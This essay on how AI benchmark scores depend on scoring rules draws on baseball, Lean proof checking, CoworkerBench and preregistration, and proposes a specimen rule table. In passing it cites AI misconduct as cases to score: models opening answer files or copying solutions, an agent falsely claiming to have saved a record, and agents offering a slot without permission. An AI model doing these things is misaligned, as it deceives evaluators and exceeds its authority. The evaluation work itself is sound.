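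A benchmark's scoring rules can mislead readers who take a score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond as a sign of how much science the model knows. Rules define a benchmark score, as they do a baseball score, so the 65% can't be wrong as a fact about the procedure, which includes a certain prompt and a certain scoring program. This is a good reason to publish the procedure. But it doesn't make the score useful for most purposes, because hardly anyone chooses a model for its ability to satisfy one particular program.

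Baseball and AI evaluation both include measurements as well as results that exist only because of a rule. A batting average, for example, is a measurement. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad is a result created by a rule, since 35 points earned one in 2025 only because the organisers set the cutoff there. Whether a model reached that cutoff is a separate question from how good it is at mathematics.

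Hart also explains why fixed rules sometimes do little harm. It doesn't matter much which side of the road people drive on, as long as they all use the same side. The two-base award is similar. Some choices in an evaluation are also like this, such as whether the model should put its answer on the first line or the last. But many scoring rules determine whether a correct answer is marked correct, so it matters a great deal which rule the evaluator picks.

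### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Some AI outputs, such as formal proofs, do have something like a ballpark's fixed field. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Doing this by hand would take far too many steps, so mathematicians use software such as Lean. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, either accepts or rejects it, with no credit for partial success or elegance.

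The biggest test of this method so far came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is central to the study of prime numbers, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to referee in the usual way. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

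The certificate rests on four conditions, which Xena had set out as questions eight days before the proof appeared:

1. The Lean statement has to be the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the statement in Mathlib.
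4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Machines settled the last three. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no extra assumption. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which rules out an altered definition. One independent checker verified the whole proof in less than half an hour.

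Like a ground rule set before play begins, the formal statement of the hypothesis also existed before Alpöge's proof, and nobody wrote it to suit that proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that had already added the statement to Mathlib.

Proof checking works even though texts have no geometry. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that its theorem statements are identical to the original ones and that all six kernels he ran accepted it. The two proofs look completely different, but no one had to decide in advance which forms of proof to allow, because the kernel checks whatever steps a proof contains.

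### When the checker is wrong

A proof checker is a scorer in Hart's sense, and its rulings can be wrong. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI help, that Lean's kernel accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one part of a definition. Someone reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

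The supposed disproof had also passed an older version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. No one concluded that the conjecture was false. Mathematicians have a standard of proof that doesn't depend on any particular program, so they could treat the kernel's result as a mistake, as Hart's players can treat a bad ruling.

Lean's developers then made such mistakes less likely. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a computer-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, so another kernel, con-ron, does the same job in a different programming language. Both kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

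### What the checker leaves to people

None of these programs can verify the first condition, that the statement is the right one. *SemantEq* (2026) notes that the kernel does not check that a formal statement "says what the informal problem says". People had to check this for the Riemann hypothesis, which was feasible because the statement is short and Mathlib already defined the zeta function.

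It can be much harder. According to Xena, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines contain the essential definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and regarded Axiom's proof as by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

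That is reasonable, because an incorrectly written statement is often false, and a false statement has no proof. The argument works less well when the mistake makes a theorem easier. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that these errors are the most likely to survive, since the statement can still be proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case in which an AI system called Aristotle solved a Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than the problem Erdős intended, but nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

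Machine translations into Lean often change a statement's meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* found such changes in 19% of translations in a pilot study of graduate-level analysis. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, in which 60.7% of the statements that were valid Lean failed a check of their meaning. The two figures come from different systems and problems, so they don't show a trend, but both are too high for an evaluator to skip checking the meaning.

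Errors in problem statements can lower or raise benchmark scores, and they did so in two benchmarks where the kernel worked correctly. In one, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove as written. Two models that had solved none of the originals then solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. In the other, the errors had made problems too easy, and correcting them lowered the models' scores.

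An evaluator also can't infer much from a correct Lean proof about the ordinary-language proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean version does not follow the written argument. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem computers can't solve in general. This result concerns translating all mathematical texts, so experts can still check one short statement. A mismatch between the two arguments doesn't undermine a theorem that Lean has verified, but it matters if the evaluator wants to grade the written proof, as the olympiad's coordinators do.

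The written account of the Riemann proof is still incomplete. Rubinstein's working guide runs to 265 pages and depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Lean has verified that the theorem is true, but evaluating how well a model explains its mathematics would require a different test. Since Alpöge worked with Claude, the verified proof also doesn't show how much Claude could have done alone.

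### Putting a fence round an answer

Evaluators can fix the boundaries of an evaluation, as a ballpark does, by restricting what counts as an answer. A multiple-choice question accepts only one of four letters, and a Lean problem accepts only a proof of a formal statement. These restrictions make scoring much easier, but each leaves something unmeasured. One benchmark problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. Its Lean version contains only the inequality, so a model can get full credit without finding those cases. A model that can prove the result on paper but writes poor Lean gets no credit.

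Stricter formats can also make models do worse, as Molfese and colleagues found on science and maths questions. The usual GPQA-Diamond prompt reduces this effect by fixing the format of only the last line and leaving the reasoning free. This works because each question has a short answer that the evaluator can separate from the rest of the output.

A customer-service conversation has no such line. To make "showed empathy" easy to check, an evaluator could require the agent to write "I'm sorry for the inconvenience". A program could detect the phrase reliably, but an agent that apologised to every customer and refused refunds it should have paid would also pass.

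## What would ground rules for an evaluation contain?

An evaluator can borrow the parts of baseball's method that don't depend on a fixed field, such as writing down outcomes before the evaluation starts, tying them to observable events, and naming a person to rule on everything else. The awards themselves don't carry over, because awarding two bases is only a convention and a score has to measure something.

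### Which cases deserve a rule?

Kaplow argues that rules usually take more work to create than standards, while standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. An evaluator writes a rule once but has to make a fresh judgement each time a standard is applied, so a rule is worth writing for a case that keeps coming up.

Suppose writing and testing a rule costs $600 and applying it costs $1 per output. Without the rule, a reviewer has to judge each output, at $16 a time. The rule pays for itself after 600 / (16 − 1) = 40 outputs. If ten models each refuse 8 of 200 questions, handling all 80 refusals costs $680 with the rule and $1,280 with a reviewer. For an oddity that turns up twice, the rule costs $602 and the reviewer costs $32.

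The answer changes when the cost of mistakes is included. Suppose each wrong verdict does $50 worth of damage, and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. Each judgement then costs $17 on average. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time costs $6 per output and pays for itself after 55 outputs. A cruder rule that is wrong 40% of the time costs $21 per output, so it never saves money, however common the case is.

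Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act. An evaluator can likewise wait to decide a rare case until it happens, and still give a careful, detailed ruling.

### A specimen set of rules

The table below gives the rules for an invented test with 200 short-answer science questions. The model may run code and must finish with one answer. The evaluator reads the table from the top and applies the first row that fits.

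| Trigger | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers confirm that the question has no single correct answer | Excluded for every model | None |
| The log shows that the model opened the answer file or copied a published solution | Scored | 0 |
| The model, or the provider's safety filter, declines to answer | Scored | 0 |
| The provider returns an error or an empty output | Rerun, up to three tries in all, then excluded | None unless a rerun succeeds |
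| The model reaches the time or length limit without giving an answer | Scored | 0 |
| The output gives two or more different final answers | Scored | 0 |
| The program cannot find an answer | Scored by a reader who cannot see the model's name | 1 if the reader finds an answer that matches the key, otherwise 0 |
| The program finds one answer | Scored | 1 if it matches the key, otherwise 0 |

The order of the rows matters because some outputs fit two of them. For example, a safety filter may block a question by returning an error code, which looks like a provider error. The refusal row comes first, so the model scores 0 and the evaluator doesn't retry the question. That suits a buyer who needs answers, but an evaluator who only wants to know how much science the model has learned might exclude refusals.

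The evaluator removes a faulty question for every model, so all models are still scored on the same test. The unintended-solution row follows METR's standard method of counting cheating as failure. The evaluator should also publish how many outputs fell under that row, because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted such outputs.

The timeout row is the easiest to dispute, because a slow server can use up a model's time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem. It gives an AI agent a job in a simulated organisation for one working day, and each turn counts as 30 simulated seconds however long the model really takes. Barres, Mekala and colleagues still needed a two-hour limit on real time, and they graded runs that reached it as they stood. Only 21 of 5,947 runs did, and 18 of those were failures.

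### Doubts, rulings and appeals

The table needs some general provisions around it:

1. If two readers cannot agree on which row fits an output, it scores 0 and the evaluator marks it as doubtful.
2. The evaluator names a referee before the run. The referee works for none of the developers and rules on anything the table does not cover, without seeing which model produced the output.
3. The referee logs the facts, the ruling and the reason. Any other output with the same facts gets the same ruling.
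4. Every published score carries the version number of the rules, starting with 1.0.
5. For 14 days after publication, a developer may appeal on the ground that the evaluator misapplied a rule. Complaints about the rule itself wait for the next version.
6. For each model, the ones, the zeros and the exclusions must add up to 200.

Doubtful outputs score zero by default. Baseball does the opposite and gives the batter the benefit of the doubt, but a zero seems better here because a model should not gain by being ambiguous. Either default would work as long as it is the same for every model, and publishing the number of doubtful outputs shows readers how much the choice could matter.

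The log also helps the evaluator decide which new rules to write. If the referee has ruled on the same issue fifty times, the next version should probably have a row for it. MLB's umpire manual has an entry for balls that strike birds, though this probably happens too rarely for the entry to be worth the effort of writing.

The appeal window is longer than the 72 hours baseball players get to challenge the official scorer, because a developer may have thousands of outputs to check. Barres and colleagues provide some evidence on what appeals might find. They had professionals do the same simulated workdays as the agents, and the professionals disputed 79 verdicts, saying they had done what the judge model marked as missing. The researchers checked each claim against the record of the person's actions and found that the judge was right in 43 cases and partly right in 30, typically because the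 person had acted late or left out something essential. The judge was wrong in two cases, and in four others the requirement was unfair. Crediting people for all six would have raised their average by only 0.7 percentage points in the main part of the study. Developers would have more reason to appeal than these participants did, but a good log should make most of their claims just as quick to settle.

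The last provision, like proving a box score, checks that the counts add up to the total. Suppose the evaluator reruns the five provider errors among the 200 outputs in the earlier example, and three are right, one is wrong and one fails again. There are then 143 ones, 56 zeros and one exclusion, which add up to 200, and the score is 143/199, or 71.9%. As in baseball, the check catches a missing entry but not a wrong verdict.

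### How much should the judge decide?

These rules suit short answers. When part of the score depends on judgement, Epstein proposes splitting the score in two. A mechanical ledger covers everything a program can check, such as whether the agent kept its commitments, made the required tool calls and stayed within its constraints. A judge scores the rest, and the evaluator has to state the judge's share of the final score. If the two parts are simply added and the judge's share is 15%, replacing the judge can change the final score by at most 15 points out of 100.

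Even a judge that controls only a small share of the points can change a ranking. Suppose agent A gets 70 points from the ledger and 10 from the judge, while agent B gets 73 and 6, so A wins by 80 to 79. If a second judge gives each of them 8, B wins by 81 to 78, although each total has moved by only two points. Stating the judge's share is also less informative when an agent must pass every requirement. In Anthropic's made-up refund case, three of the four requirements belong in the ledger and only empathy needs a judge, but the judge can still fail an agent that met the other three.

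In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) similarly distinguishes failures that anyone can verify in an agent's log from scores that depend on a judge's opinion. For example, an agent may claim to have saved a record without calling the tool that saves it, and anyone can see from the log that the call is missing. Under the proposal, experts write scoring guidelines, audit rules and fallback policies before testing begins. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software carries out these tests, so other groups should check how well the method works.

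CoworkerBench instead uses a judge model to rule on every requirement, because a text search cannot distinguish asserting a figure from mentioning it to reject it. To make the requirements precise, the researchers give each of the 566 checks a list of things to accept and a list of things to reject, with about six entries in each on average. In one task, an agent working for a television station has to tell an advertiser that a programme has been displaced. The agent may say that the sales manager will be in touch about a new slot, but it may not suggest a particular slot, even tentatively, before the sales manager has agreed in writing.

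Before using a task, the researchers test these checks on a model workday, which must pass, and on about seven deliberately wrong versions, each of which must fail the checks written for it. An evaluator could test the specimen table the same way, by inventing an output for each row and a few more that nearly fit a row.

The checks make a large difference to the verdicts. Five models read 446 runs without seeing the checks and judged whether the agent had handled the day well. Four objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the benchmark's judge had failed. In the television task, the models consistently approved of two runs in which the agent had offered a slot without permission. On a different set of runs, a second judge model that saw the checks agreed with the benchmark's own judge on 178 of 180 verdicts. These results don't prove that the checks are right, but the people who reviewed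 the checks rated the great majority as fair.

The CoworkerBench judge can mark a check "undecidable" as well as pass or fail. It must quote evidence for its ruling, and a program looks up each quotation. A run passes only if every check passes. If the judge cannot decide a check, the researchers leave the run unscored. They also void a run, whatever the agent did, if the simulated world went wrong, for example if a simulated colleague did not send a scripted message word for word.

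When a run hit a fault that the agent did not cause, the researchers ran it again, up to three tries in all. They left out the 53 of 6,000 runs that still had no grade. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, succeeded in all three runs on 50.0% of the tasks with three graded runs. The researchers calculated that its figure for all 100 tasks would be between 47.0% and 50.0%, depending on what the missing runs would have shown.

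It is fair to leave a run unscored when an incomplete record makes it impossible to judge, but too generous when the agent caused the problem by writing something ambiguous. The specimen rules therefore give an ambiguous answer a zero and exclude an output only when the question or the provider was at fault.

### Reporting standards

Two other proposals concern what evaluators publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and draws up a framework that covers an evaluation from design to publication, including the protocol and scoring method that the evaluator settles before the run. The paper's cards are usable even if an evaluator leaves fields blank. Software fills in most fields from existing records and flags what is missing. Published results seldom contain commitments made before the run, so the cards leave those to a linked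 preregistration.

The researchers applied the cards to about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the length limit. When more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Differences in edge-case rules may explain some of these discrepancies, but the published records usually don't include enough detail to tell.

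*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower but has more requirements. It covers reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report should describe the scoring method, how the developer created the grading criteria, and how it checked their quality. If people did the grading, the report should state how well they agreed, and if a model did it, whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. The developer should also say what results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, what would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether it registered those conditions in advance.

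STREAM assesses how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is. A developer could therefore satisfy it by clearly describing a bad rule for timeouts, or perhaps without mentioning timeouts at all. Epstein's proposed statement on grading methods goes further on edge cases, covering whether the judge may abstain, how abstentions count, and what happens to refusals and to outputs that the software cannot read. It also includes the number of graded items behind each conclusion. One of the wargame's published findings was based on 15 rulings, and that finding's count changed every time a judge ruled again.

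None of these proposals specifies a score for refusals. They would make the specimen table easier to find and compare, but the evaluator would still have to write it.

### Registering the rules first

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) registered rules like these for *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, in a plan filed on the public registry AsPredicted on 25 March 2026. The plan fixed the data, the prompts, the rules for reading and excluding outputs, and the threshold for a positive result. In their template for other researchers, users define an invalid output and state how they will handle one, for example by rerunning it once with identical settings before dropping it. They also state how many invalid outputs would make them abandon a model.

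Registering a plan is weak protection if the model is already available, because a researcher can privately try a dozen prompts or scoring rules and register the one that gives the desired result. Thomas and colleagues therefore register the plan and then use the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this approach on questions with known answers. In one test, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed that none were. Seven setups produced a false finding with the previous model, but only one of them did with the new model. In a broader comparison of 20 models, moving to the next model prevented a false finding about 73% of the time.

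They were studying models as research tools, but an evaluator can use the same method. Rules registered in December cannot have been tuned to favour a model released in January.

Where the rules are registered also matters. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), which compares a model's scores for research papers with peer reviewers' decisions, fixed its analysis plan and exclusion rules before matching the scores to the decisions. It dates the plan by when a public website received it, because people can forge the dates in their own files. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a replication of work in robotics, lists how long each rule existed before the data that tested it, in one case 1.3 hours. Its project history had been rewritten once, which made some early entries harder to trace, a problem that a public registry avoids.

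Evaluators can still amend a registered plan. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 logged amendments to its own plan, each with a record of how the researchers verified it. With so many changes, readers may reasonably wonder how much of the original plan survived, but they can check the log. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes another safeguard for auditing AI research agents. The evaluator registers the validity and stopping rules and keeps the final scores sealed until a registered procedure has chosen which result to submit, so nobody can pick the result with the best score.

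### What if developers train for the rules?

Developers can learn from published rules how to score well. Kaplow regards this partly as an advantage, since people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. If developers learn that two conflicting answers score 0, they may train their models to commit to one, which users would probably want anyway.

When a rule checks a stand-in for the real goal, such as counting an apology as empathy, the evaluator should look for a better trigger or give the decision to a judge. Refusals are a less clear-cut case. A developer who knows that refusals score 0 may train a model to guess, so the evaluator can penalise wrong answers. On a test with four options, deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer makes a blind guess worth nothing on average (¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0).

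The evaluator can publish the rules and keep the questions private, since knowing how a test treats timeouts doesn't help anyone answer a chemistry question. Lists of acceptable and unacceptable answers reveal more, so an evaluator may want to withhold them until after the run. The evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file containing the lists, before the run and the file itself afterwards, so that anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. If some details are too dangerous ever to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the report.

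### Rescoring old outputs

Rules that an evaluator sets early will contain mistakes, and a promise to follow them can keep those mistakes in place. Baseball mostly accepts this and still counts the bounced home runs of the 1920s as home runs. An evaluator has no reason to preserve wrong scores just because they followed the rules at the time.

To keep scores comparable, an evaluator should save every output and rescore it when the rules change. Suppose model A scored 70% under version 1.0, and model B later scores 74% under version 1.1, which accepts more ways of writing the same answer. If A's saved outputs score 73% under version 1.1, three points of B's four-point lead came from the rule change and only one from the model. The evaluator should publish both of A's scores, and use the log of rulings to decide whether to revise the rules before calculating which model the change would help.

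This works only if the evaluator has saved enough. In CoworkerBench, the judge reads a snapshot of everything the run left behind, including mailboxes, files and calendars, so researchers can grade an old run against corrected checks without repeating it. They regraded the human participants' workdays this way, but some workdays kept their first grade, mostly on a task whose checks nobody had updated. The researchers therefore limited their detailed comparison of people and agents to workdays graded on the same checks.

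Some rule changes need new outputs. If version 1.1 raises the length limit, nobody can tell from an unfinished answer how the model would have ended it, and the developer may have since withdrawn the model. Judge models also change. Epstein repeated some rulings after six weeks with a preview model that its provider could have altered, so part of the difference may have come from any update. An evaluator who rescores old outputs with a newer judge should run that judge under both versions of the rules. Otherwise, the effect of changing judges could be mistaken for the effect of a new rule.
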